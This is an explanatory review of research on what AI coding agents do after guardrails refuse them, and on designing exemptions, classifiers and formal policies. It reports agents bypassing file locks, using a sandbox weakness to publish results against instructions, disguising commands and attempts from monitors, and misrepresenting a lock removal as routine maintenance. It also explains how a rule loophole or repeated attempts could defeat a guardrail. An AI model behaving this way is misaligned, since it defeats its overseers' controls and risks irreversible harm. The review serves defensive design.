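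Among the models of 2025, Choi and colleagues found that more capable ones exploited more loopholes, but noticing the ambiguity was part of the difficulty in their tests. The institute's researchers found no relation between capability and cheating, and CyberScoop reports that they attribute the differences between models to training and alignment techniques. Gray Swan's results also suggest that more capable models don't necessarily cheat more, since OpenAI's flagship has the lowest rate in the table. A plausible reading is that frontier models can all notice a gap like `tmp/`, and that their training largely determines whether they use it.

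Whether these findings apply to guardrails depends on how general the tendency to exploit loopholes is, and some signs suggest that it spreads from one task to another. In SocioHack, a model trained only on the real rules found more of the planted loopholes than models trained directly on the systems that contained them. The largest gap was more than 15 percentage points. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat be accepted went on to cheat on a new problem that came with no examples, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one.

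*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) is the nearest thing to a test with planted exemptions. It builds detectable shortcuts into command-line tasks so that software can identify cheating without relying on a model's judgement. But the shortcuts are in the checks that decide whether the agent has completed the task. An agent that games such a check gets credit for work it didn't do, whereas an agent that games an exemption carries out an action that someone meant to stop. Developers may have trained their models to treat those two situations very differently, so the rate at which models game checks is a poor substitute for the rate at which they game exemptions. Records of coding sessions in which a guardrail has just refused a command are closer to the situation that *s* describes.

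## What agents do when a guardrail refuses them

Suppose the guardrail refuses `custdb delete --all`. The agent can stop and report the refusal, ask someone for approval, or do the job in a way the rules allow. It can also send the same command again, or change the command so that it fits an exemption and still deletes the records. Only changing the command in this way adds to *s*, the share of harmful actions reshaped to fit an exemption. Developers' reports show that agents sometimes get around a refusal on purpose. In experiments, they did so in anywhere from none to nearly all of the runs, depending largely on the model and what it had been told about the limit.

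### What developers see in their own agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described in *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. A model reads almost every session, including the agent's reasoning, and people review the more serious cases. OpenAI found that agents could be too eager to get around restrictions to finish a user's task, especially when the request unintentionally encouraged it. Some agents disguised commands to get past a monitor. OpenAI had seen no sabotage and no scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals.

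OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work on a single problem for a very long time. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, but this one often kept trying. In one test, its instructions were to post results only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked entrants to submit them to a public code repository. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then submitted its results to the repository. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method and later used it.

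In another case, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. An automated check blocked its first attempt, and the model disguised the next one so the check wouldn't detect it. It stated this purpose both to the user and in its reasoning.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model after incidents like these. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the ones they missed were low severity. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

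Anthropic's account of its own agent is more favourable. Anthropic reports that when the classifier in auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user, but the company doesn't say how often. In one internal case, an upload to a company drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next. The harmful attempt followed an ordinary error, so it's worth monitoring what agents do after ordinary errors as well as after guardrail refusals.

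These incidents show that agents can adapt to a refusal, but not how often they do. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the AI research lab Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from its own staff. One model judged each session against a written rubric, and a second challenged every finding of severe misbehaviour. In 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, the agent severely evaded monitoring, meaning it weakened the monitoring or review of its work without permission, and did so flagrantly or with serious consequences.

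That figure is a share of all sessions, and many sessions probably contain no refusal. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, the classifier refuses something in about 10% of sessions. If SWE-chat had the same proportion, and every severe case followed a refusal, 19% of the sessions with a refusal would contain severe evasion. The true figure could be much lower, because some severe cases may not involve a refusal, such as when an agent skips a review that no software enforces. Counting milder cases could make it higher.

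### Agents that stop and report

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested what agents do when software enforces a boundary. The agents were Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode (an open-source coding agent, here running a DeepSeek model). Dhuri turned off their permission prompts and placed a gate between each agent and a mock online service. The gate, a fixed filter with no model in it, blocked and logged forbidden requests.

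Each task gave the agent a reason to cross a boundary. In some, the service refused the normal request, and the documentation described an older route marked "do not use" that would have completed the job. In others, the agent could take a destructive shortcut, or a file contained a planted instruction to send an access token to another address.

Agents made forbidden requests in 5 of 90 runs behind the gate, and the gate blocked every one. All five were among the 30 runs with OpenCode and DeepSeek. Claude Code and Codex made no forbidden requests in the other 60. In four of the five runs, the agent made one forbidden request and didn't try again after the gate refused it. In the fifth, the agent made seven forbidden requests.

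In all 30 gated runs where the service refused the normal request, the agent eventually stopped and reported the refusal, though in one run it tried the forbidden route first. When the destructive shortcut was available, agents asked for confirmation in at least 19 of 30 runs and tried to use the shortcut in one.

This is good evidence that current agents often respect a boundary, but the study is small. Even if the runs were independent, seeing no attempts in 60 of them would be compatible with a true attempt rate of nearly 5%, and these runs were not fully independent because they shared the same few tasks. Dhuri had planned to run the same groups without the gate, but a script error prevented it. In a separate group of 45 runs with no gate, a forbidden request reached the service in 7 runs, 6 of which involved OpenCode.

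The gate also had no exemptions. Dhuri could list the forbidden requests in advance and block them all, so an agent trying to get past the gate had no permitted wording to aim for. The results therefore indicate how often agents try to get past a refusal, but not how often they would succeed if the rule had a loophole.

### Why repetition is not evasion

Agents behave differently when a limit comes without an explanation. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 89 command-line tasks under increasingly strict security policies. Under the strictest policy, the operating system allowed connections only to approved network addresses, kept most folders read-only and prevented agents from gaining administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about the policy, so they discovered each limit when an action failed.

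Of the 2,051 runs under this policy with complete enough records, 675 (33%) had at least one blocked action. Runs with a network block averaged 10.5 network denials, which Davidovich and colleagues attribute mostly to the agents' persistence. Runs with a block on administrator rights averaged only 1.4 denials of that kind.

Ten denials in a log may reflect ordinary retrying rather than an attack on the guardrail. Retrying is normal practice when a network connection fails, and some programs retry on their own, so one decision by the agent can produce several denials. Repetition also doesn't help an agent get past a fixed rule, which gives the same answer to the same action unless circumstances have changed. An agent that sends `custdb delete --all` ten times is no closer to an exemption than it was after the first attempt.

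*Agent Meltdowns* (2026), which categorises agents' misbehaviour, treats a single normal retry after a temporary network error as harmless. But it counts repeated retries against a rate limit as evasion, which makes sense because rate limits exist to restrict repetition.

Repetition can also defeat a check that doesn't always give the same answer. Suppose a classifier misses a dangerous command with probability *m* on each attempt, and its errors are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* identical attempts gets through is:

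> 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

If *m* is 11%, the rate at which Anthropic's classifier missed the dangerous commands in its experiment with testers, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 30% after three attempts and 90% after twenty. The real chances should be lower, because a classifier probably makes similar errors on identical commands. Still, the calculation shows why auto mode's limits of three and twenty refusals are useful. According to Anthropic, Claude Code ends the process at either limit in unattended runs, where there is no user to take over.

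#### Permitted alternatives

Most agents in *Permission Denied* neither gave up nor repeated themselves until time ran out. On the 82 tasks that were still possible under the strictest policy, success fell from 72.5% of runs without restrictions to 65.1% with them. Timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. Early stops barely changed, from 2.4% to 2.7%, but they include only failed runs among the shortest tenth for each task, so this figure doesn't measure how many agents eventually reported the block.

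Davidovich and colleagues also read 200 restricted runs of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on two tasks. The median cost roughly tripled, almost entirely because the agent abandoned the blocked route and built an alternative, for example by assembling its tools from source code or using substitute data.

Whether such an alternative is evasion depends on what the rule was for. If a company blocks a download site because it doesn't trust the site, an agent that gets the same package from an approved source has done what the company wanted. If the company wanted to keep the package itself off its machines, the approved source is a loophole. The agent may do the same thing in both cases, and it can't tell from an error such as "connection refused" which case it is in.

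Giving a reason helps agents find an acceptable alternative. *LEANGUARD* compares a bare refusal with one that names the violated rule and gives a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm. With the fuller message, agents repeated blocked calls less often and recovered 48 refused actions instead of 34. Task success rose for four of the five models.

These were fairly small models, and the method's risk depends on the exemption. It is safe to tell an agent that it needs a customer's confirmation if the guardrail gets the confirmation from a trusted record, but telling it that deletions need `tmp/` in the command shows it how to get other deletions past the guardrail.

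### Protected files and written rules

The highest rates of evasion come from tests in which an agent needs to change a file and finds it locked. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through. A second model then continued each session by playing the user and writing the results of the agent's commands. In one scenario, the agent had to edit a file but got a read-only error. A judge model counted any action meant to unlock the file or change it another way.

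The three agents tested, running GPT-5.6 Terra, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each did this in 87 to 94 of their 100 sessions. They tended to treat the error as an obstacle to get around, and one Kimi K3 run tried six ways to do so.

A read-only error is ambiguous, though, because someone may have locked the file on purpose or its permissions may be wrong. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the test with a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing the lock, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 sessions.

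Agrawal, Gil and Scheurer (*Door's Locked, Try the Window*, 2026) ran a similar test on older models, with a lock that the operating system enforced. The table covers their tasks in which the code that needed fixing was locked. They counted a run only if the agent got around the lock and the tests then passed, whereas Lim and Neo also counted attempts.

| What the agent was told about locked files | Model | Runs with a bypass |
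|---|---|---|
| nothing | GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87–94% |
| don't edit them or change their permissions | GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% |
| don't edit them or change their permissions | Kimi K3 | 13% |
| nothing | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% |
| nothing | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% |
| nothing | GPT-5.4 | 99% |
| don't edit them | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% |
| don't edit them | GPT-5.4 | 46% |
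| stop and report the problem | all three older models | 0% |

The older Claude models often took "don't edit" literally and produced the same effect without editing the locked file, which is specification gaming of the prohibition. An instruction to stop and report worked every time, probably because it gave the agent a way to finish its assignment without changing anything. The newer models may be better at following a prohibition, but they also received a broader rule and different tasks.

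Written rules also seemed to matter in Dhuri's experiment. Without a rules file, OpenCode used an access token it found in the project in all five runs of one set of tasks. With a file that forbade using credentials it hadn't been given, no such token reached the service in five runs, though the gate blocked one attempt.

Dhuri recorded bypass attempts in 5 of 90 runs, while Lim and Neo recorded bypasses in about nine of ten sessions. The results are much closer when Lim and Neo's agents have a written rule. In both studies, two agents then stay within the limit and a third sometimes crosses it, but it isn't the same agent. A DeepSeek model made all the attempts in Dhuri's gated runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro obeyed the written rule in all of Lim and Neo's sessions. Dhuri couldn't tell which DeepSeek version had run, and the studies also used different tasks and surrounding software. A team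 therefore needs to test the combination of model and software it uses.

The type of refusal also matters. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the agent's own login failed but a colleague's was available. Agents used the colleague's login in only 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, although in some sessions they never came across it.

These figures suggest how much *s* could vary, but they aren't estimates of it, since unlocking a file isn't the same as fitting an exemption. Kimi K3's 13% would be above the 11% break-even point in the earlier example where reviewers catch 17% of harmful actions.

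### Why agents look for another route

Anthropic gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager to finish the task, misunderstand what the action will affect, follow hostile instructions in something it has read, or pursue a goal of its own. Changing the agent's instructions should affect its behavior differently in each case.

Excess zeal is the explanation with the most support. If an agent gets around a guardrail to complete its assignment, adding a report to the assignment should remove the incentive, and in the test by Agrawal and colleagues it did. Zeal also fits the behavior of OpenAI's long-running model, whose messages to the user disclosed that it was evading a check. An agent with a secret purpose would have had reason to hide the evasion.

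Misunderstanding also explains much of this behaviour. Two of Lim and Neo's agents bypassed the lock in about nine of ten sessions, but never did so once a rule made the lock's purpose clear, which suggests that they had mistaken the error for a fault. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that on a benchmark of harmless tasks, removing an explicit statement of what Claude Code was authorised to do raised its rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. The agent seemed to depend on that statement instead of working out the limits from the task. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long sessions.

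But misunderstanding can't explain every case. In one session, Kimi K3 called the rule "a hard constraint" and concluded, "I need to work around it." In another, before any written rule was added, GPT-5.6 Terra found a second lock on the file. Lim and Neo say it recognised the lock as deliberate. It removed the lock without consulting the user and presented this as routine maintenance. Zeal and misunderstanding may also combine, since an agent intent on finishing is more likely to interpret a lock as a mistake.

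Hostile instructions cause some attempts. Three of the five attempts in Dhuri's gated runs followed a planted instruction. In a larger test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, all 720 hijacking attacks failed against each of three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with Codex's automatic review and 19.03% with full access. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated its review system. Hostile instructions don't explain the locked-file results, because nobody planted any in those tests.

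There is little evidence that agents work around guardrails to pursue goals of their own. In March, OpenAI reported no such cases, and Anthropic had seen none in practice when it introduced auto mode. These findings are weaker than the evidence for zeal to finish the task, because a model with a hidden goal might behave well whenever it expected someone to notice, while an agent that openly announces its workaround is much easier to find in a log.

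### When the motive matters to a designer

A guardrail's designer often doesn't need to know why an agent acted, because the customer records are lost even if the agent deleted them to be helpful. Anthropic's defence is to block the action, whichever of the four explanations is true. A guardrail that required evidence of bad intent would allow most of the actions described here, because the agents were trying to do what somebody had asked.

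What the designer should tell an agent after a refusal depends on why the agent might try to get around it. An instruction to stop and report helps when the agent is too eager to finish its task, and an explanation of the rule helps when the agent has misunderstood it. Neither can be relied on when the agent is already following an attacker's instructions, so the guardrail has to block the action even if the agent doesn't cooperate.

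The reason agents evade refusals also affects how far a designer can trust a low measured value of *s*. If they do it mainly out of zeal or confusion, tests with realistic tasks and the same refusal messages should give a reasonable estimate. If an attacker is choosing the actions, or a model behaves differently when it expects to be watched, *s* could be near zero in every test and much higher in use. An exemption that is safe only if *s* is low therefore needs more evidence than one that would do little damage even if every refused action were reshaped to fit it.

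## Choosing who or what decides that an exemption applies

An agent trying to finish its task is a poor judge of whether its command fits an exemption, so someone or something else has to decide. The invented company could use a text search for `tmp/`, a formal policy that checks the company's approval records, a second model, a manager, or a trial run that shows which records the command would delete. Each uses different evidence and makes different mistakes.

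| Decider | What it examines | Predictability | Main cost | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | the words of the command | same words, same answer | upkeep of the pattern | accepts a harmful command that has the right words |
| Formally checked policy | recorded facts and past actions | same facts, same answer | expert work to write it and connect it to trusted data | faithfully applies a mistaken rule or a false record |
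| Classifier | the command and the conversation | similar cases usually get similar answers | a model call for each action | takes a related request for consent |
| Person | what the prompt shows, plus what they already know | varies with the person and their fatigue | attention and waiting | approves without reading |
| Check of effects | what the command does in a trial run | depends on the trial and on who judges the result | a sandbox that resembles the real system | misses effects that come later or happen elsewhere |

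A trial run only supplies evidence. A rule, a model or a person still has to judge it.

### Precise rules and open standards

Suppose the company can exempt either deletions of "at most 100 records", which legal scholars would call a rule, or deletions of "no more records than the task requires", which they would call a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires only afterwards, when it applies the standard. Rules usually take more work to create, and standards usually take more work to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the court judging their actions.

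Whether a rule or a standard takes less work therefore depends on how often the question comes up. Suppose a precise rule takes an engineer ten hours to write and no time to apply, while a standard takes one hour to write and two minutes of a manager's time per deletion. The rule saves time overall after 270 deletions. If a model applies the standard in three seconds, the rule saves time only after 10,800 deletions, even if a second of computer time counts as much as a second of the engineer's. Cheap models make standards practical in many places where only a rule used to be.

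Kaplow also argues that people follow rules more closely when they can easily work out in advance what the rules require. Knowing exactly where a limit lies can help an agent comply, but it also lets the agent aim just inside the limit. A standard makes that harder, but less so than in law, because a taxpayer may wait years for a ruling, whereas an agent can propose a command and learn in seconds whether it is allowed.

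### Form and substance in *Gregory v. Helvering*

Courts have long dealt with people who meet the wording of an exemption but defeat its purpose. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a tax exemption for shares that a company distributes as part of a "reorganization". The statute defined this as a transfer of assets to another company that the same owners control immediately afterwards.

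Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 valuable shares in a company called Monitor. If United had simply handed over the shares, Gregory would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, in September 1928:

1. Gregory set up a new company, Averill.
2. Three days later, United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its own shares to Gregory.
3. Three days after that, Averill dissolved and gave the Monitor shares to Gregory, who sold them at once for $133,333.33.

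Averill did no other business. Gregory argued that the transfer had every element of the statutory definition. The Court agreed that the steps followed the statute's terms but still denied the exemption, writing that to rule otherwise would "exalt artifice above reality". It accepted that people may use lawful means to reduce their taxes, and it set Gregory's motive aside. It asked whether the transaction was what the statute intended, and found that nobody had reorganised any business.

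In guardrail notation, *E(a)* was true as worded, *P(a)* was false, and the Court read the purpose into the condition. This approach suits a guardrail because it depends on what happened instead of why. A guardrail may be able to find out what a deletion would do, but it can't easily establish an agent's motive. The Court also looked at the whole sequence of steps, and American courts later developed a doctrine that treats linked steps as one transaction. A guardrail that did the same could stop an agent from moving live records into `tmp/` and then emptying the folder.

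One objection is that such decisions are hard to predict. The tax appeals board ruled for Gregory, and two courts then ruled the other way on the same facts. If a guardrail allows one deletion and refuses a similar one the next day, the company will have trouble explaining the exemption to its staff or auditors.

Under an open standard, whoever wants an exemption can also argue for it. Gregory persuaded the board, and a language model can almost effortlessly produce a plausible argument for any deletion. A court also hears from the tax authority, but a guardrail that reads an agent's explanation usually gets no input from anyone else.

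### Claude Code's classifier

To guard against persuasion, Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier in auto mode. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the software strips out the agent's prose, the descriptions it attaches to its calls, and the results its tools return. The agent therefore can't use its prose to tell the classifier that the user "implicitly approved" a deletion, and the classifier never reads instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page.

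The classifier's prompt has a fixed part, which explains how to judge an action, and parts that an organisation can edit. It sets out this order:

1. Block rules. There are more than twenty by default, covering actions such as destroying data, weakening security and bypassing review. The classifier is supposed to judge an action's real effect instead of its wording, so it treats a chain of commands as one action, and if the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier evaluates the script.
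2. Allow exceptions, such as the one for installing packages the project already declares.
3. User intent. The classifier asks whether the user authorised this particular action, as opposed to one related to the user's goal. Whatever the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction.

The allow exceptions are fairly close to rules, while the test of user intent is a standard.

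Anthropic also tested the classifier with different inputs. It did worse on a set of overeager actions when its input included the agent's messages and tool results. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. The version Anthropic chose can't always determine where the agent got a detail. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job `abc123`, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

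When one agent delegates work to a second, the first agent's instructions replace the user's messages, so everything the second agent does looks authorised. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier at the handover, when it can still compare the task with what the user asked for.

#### Error rates

The classifier has two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding.

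| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions let through, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data let through, from 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, so it reduces false positives and adds false negatives. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because an 8.5% false positive rate would interrupt agents too often.

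The 17% figure matters most for exemptions, but it is imprecise. It amounts to about 9 of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample contains only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it omits mistakes that nobody noticed. The figures also describe an early version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic later reported that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested, including in the study with 1,053 testers.

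*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, an article from the outlet Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing, reports a much worse result on harder cases: an independent test with 128 ambiguous scenarios found a false negative rate of 81.0%. Some of the harm came through file edits inside the project, which auto mode doesn't send to the classifier. Ordinary requests are presumably less ambiguous on average, so 81% isn't an estimate of the false negative rate in daily use, but it does suggest that the classifier is weakest where the user's wishes are unclear.

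#### Seeing the danger and misreading the consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified a dangerous action, such as a deletion or a force-push, but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. The user might have said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), which doesn't mention overwriting history, or might have approved one similar action earlier. Anthropic calls this "approval-shaped evidence".

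The invented guardrail had the same flaw. It checked that a manager had approved some deletion, but not that the approval covered the records in question. Anthropic tried to correct the classifier by rewording its instructions, but found no rewording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. For consequential actions, it seems better to use a classifier to detect danger and to check the scope of consent another way, such as against a list of approved records.

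*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests this ability directly by placing each of 50 scenarios in four authorisation contexts. One guard model, PolicyGuard, failed to return a valid label for 67 of the 160 test inputs. A guardrail therefore also needs a rule for cases where its classifier gives no usable answer, and the safe choice is not to apply the exemption.

### How well models apply exceptions

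An exemption can depend on conditions other than consent. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) tested how well models apply written policies in general. A model reads a policy and a conversation between a user and a chatbot, then lists every rule the conversation breaks. At the test's lowest level, the rules are independent. The next level adds exception rules, which can waive another rule, and conditional rules, which can make another rule stricter.

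GPT-5.5, the best of ten general-purpose models overall, listed exactly the right rules in 54.0% of cases at the lowest level and 35.3% at the next. That next level introduced the two kinds of rule together, so we can't tell from the drop how much trouble exceptions cause by themselves.

It may not even show that the added rules are harder to apply. The average policy grew from 16.1 rules to 28.7, and one mistake anywhere makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose the model judges each rule correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others. It then gets a policy of *n* rules entirely right with probability *q*ⁿ, and the two scores imply:

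> *q* = 0.540^(1/16.1) ≈ 96.2% at the lowest level
>
> *q* = 0.353^(1/28.7) ≈ 96.4% at the next

So the same accuracy per rule could produce both scores. Real errors aren't independent, but the benchmark's measure of individual errors also works out to roughly 4% of rules at each level.

Another result fits this reading. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 about one rule at a time, with the relevant context, its exact-match score was 51.5% on policies with exceptions and conditional rules and 47.8% on policies without them. The same method raised the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, a model for applying custom policies, from 2.0% to 42.3% on the policies with exceptions. A maintainer would probably get better results by giving a classifier one base rule with its exemptions instead of the whole policy. This takes more model calls, and someone must first work out which exemptions belong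 to which rule.

Exceptions were the main source of errors at the second level for most models. The models often applied an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation showed that the exception didn't apply. Auto mode's classifier makes much the same mistake when judging consent.

*SafePyramid* has no human baseline and tests conversations instead of agents' actions. GPT-5.5 is no longer a leading model, so newer models may well score higher.

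### Exemptions written by a model

Another model can also write the exemptions that a classifier uses. *SafeHarbor* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes an exemption for every prohibition. It starts with a record of an agent carrying out a harmful task and finds the three most similar harmless ones. A model then writes a prohibition that covers the harmful task and an exemption that protects the harmless ones. The system stores these pairs by topic and merges or refines them as new examples arrive.

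A small scoring model passes requests that are clearly harmless. For any other request, the system retrieves the closest pairs, and a language model decides whether the request breaks the prohibition or falls under the exemption.

Because the exemptions are a separate component, the researchers could remove them and measure the difference. They used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless agent tasks:

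| | With exemptions | Without exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 89.2% | 94.3% |
| Harmless requests refused | 9.1% | 25.0% |

The exemptions prevented nearly two thirds of the wrong refusals but let through about 5 more of every 100 harmful requests. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common harmful requests are. If 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful, the exemptions prevent about 1,570 wrong refusals and let through 5 more harmful requests, a ratio of roughly 300 to 1. If 10% are harmful, the ratio falls to about 28 to 1. Both ratios assume that nobody learns the exemptions and writes requests to fit them.

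One of the generated exemptions allows an agent to look up public profiles and send "benign communications" that contain no personal attacks or misleading content. The word "benign" makes *P(a)* part of the exemption condition. This avoids the crude errors of text matching, but the model applying the exemption must judge what counts as benign. In the researchers' example, a user asks the agent to find a woman's Instagram posts, work out where she works and report her for an unprofessional picture. The lookup alone would fit the exemption, but the judging model refused the request because of its overall purpose. Without that model, the system refused only 67.6% of harmful requests.

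In a separate test of models acting as judges, giving GPT-4o the retrieved rules cut its wrong refusals from 42.3% to 12.0% but raised the share of attacks it let through from 1.4% to 9.1%. Written exemptions can therefore make a capable judge more permissive toward both harmless requests and attacks. Most of the models in these tests are old. The judge also rules only on the user's request, so it wouldn't catch an agent that goes beyond a harmless request halfway through.

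### A policy with a proof

A formally checked policy removes this dependence on a model's judgement at the moment of decision. In *LEANGUARD*, the policy's author writes three kinds of rule. Permits authorise a class of action, requirements state what must also be true, and forbids rule an action out. The guardrail allows an action only if:

> at least one permit holds, **and** every applicable requirement holds, **and** no forbid applies, **and** no relevant check produces an error

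A broad permit can't override an unmet requirement. For example, adding a permit for deletions in `tmp/` doesn't remove the requirement that a customer confirm the deletion.

The policies are written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. *LEANGUARD* proves that its decisions follow the policy for every possible history, not only the tested ones. Lean checks the proof once, when a developer builds the policy, so individual decisions need no new proof.

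This certainty takes work. The policies for the three customer-service domains in τ²-bench have 45 rules in 583 lines of code and cover 43 tools. A language model drafted them from the written policy, and people corrected the drafts. The proof does not catch mistakes made at this stage. For example, two of the rules were stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and they accounted for 164 of the 1,702 calls that *LEANGUARD* stopped.

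When agents learned why a call had failed, they completed slightly fewer ordinary tasks with the guardrail than without it (70.9% compared with 72.7%), a difference that could be due to chance. When they got a refusal with no explanation, they completed 68.9%, and that drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers also used a language model to look for executed calls that broke the written policy. It flagged 9.7% of sessions without the guardrail and 6.5% with the guardrail and its explanations. An audit of the remaining cases found mistakes by both the model and the formal policy. The model wrongly flagged 18 activations of mobile roaming that were allowed because the customer's line was abroad, which the formal policy had checked. But it also applied requirements that nobody had put into the formal policy.

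*LEANGUARD* checks tool calls, so it can't stop an agent from causing harm through what the agent tells a customer. Attacks of that kind succeeded in 30.2% of guarded customer-service and travel sessions and 41.0% of unguarded ones.

#### Repairing a refused action

*LEANGUARD* can also search for a similar action that the policy allows. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent asks to spend 70, the search can propose 40. In a test on recorded refusals, it found a provably allowed alternative for 88 of the 252 caused by an unsuitable value in the call. The median search took 2 milliseconds.

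Searching for the nearest allowed version of a blocked action is useful when the policy is sound, but risky when an exemption has a loophole. If the exemption covers any command that contains `tmp/`, the nearest allowed version of a harmful deletion is the same deletion with `tmp/` added somewhere, so the search would do the rewording that the guardrail is supposed to prevent. *LEANGUARD* limits the search to edits that preserve the user's intent, which doesn't help if the intended deletion is the problem. A maintainer should therefore restrict automatic repairs to values that limit the harm, such as an amount of money or a list of approved records.

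### Approval by consequences

A policy or classifier can only assess effects that its evidence reveals. To gather that evidence, Caper, a system from Wu and colleagues, runs a command in an isolated container before deciding whether to approve it, and records the command's requests to the operating system. It condenses this record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output, and any passwords or other protected data the command read. A model then compares the report with the user's task. If the command is refused, the agent receives a reason.

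The researchers tested whether this evidence helps tell harmful commands from harmless ones. In each of their 102 tasks about deleted or overwritten files, a routine command ran a tool that did the damage. Each task also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so an approver that reads only the request and the command cannot tell the two apart.

| Approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
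|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model, reading only the dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same model with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same model with observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without evidence, the model could be safe only by also blocking most of the harmless commands. Predicted effects prevented slightly more harm than observed effects, but they didn't help the model allow the harmless counterparts of harmful commands. Observed effects did help it allow harmless commands, as an exemption is meant to do.

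In one task, the user asked the agent to run a database migration with `make migrate`, which also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and its model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

Good evidence doesn't make up for a model that judges poorly. When a weaker model used the report, it blocked 4.9% of safe twins instead of 53.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

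Caper is fairly quick and inexpensive to run. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the sandbox added half a second to an allowed command. Model fees came to about two cents per task. But Caper stops some useful work. On the separate set of 682 tasks, agents safely completed 48.6% with Caper and 57.4% without any approval step.

The method's main weakness is that a trial shows only what the program does while it is being tested. A program could detect the sandbox and do nothing harmful there, delay its harm, or spread it over several commands that look harmless. It could also print text meant to mislead the model that reads the report.

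Caper also can't undo effects outside its container, such as changes to the invented company's customer database. For the database, the company could use a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect only when the program commits it. The guardrail would run the deletion inside a transaction, read the list of affected records, and commit only if the approval covers all of them. This gives the guardrail the set *D* directly, even when a script chooses the records. It works only if the guardrail controls the commit and the deletion doesn't trigger anything else, such as an automatic email, before the commit.

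### Which questions need a person

None of these methods can show what a user wants but hasn't said. One of Anthropic's engineers asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. A trial run would have shown which branches the agent would delete, but only the engineer knew whether the request was meant to include them.

A person is therefore most useful for giving consent, and a guardrail can make that easier by asking a narrow question. A manager can check "Delete these 12 customer records?" but will mostly just say yes to "Run this script?" Anthropic says that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Users can easily overlook the difference between auto mode and human review now that interactive sessions start in auto mode by default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*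 (2026). They may be relying on the classifier without having compared it with the alternatives.

### Combining deciders

The company can divide the checks for its own exemption in the same way. The database server can check for a dry-run mark, a transaction can show which records a deletion affects, and a formal policy can compare those records with a manager-approved list. A classifier can then look for dangers that no rule covers.

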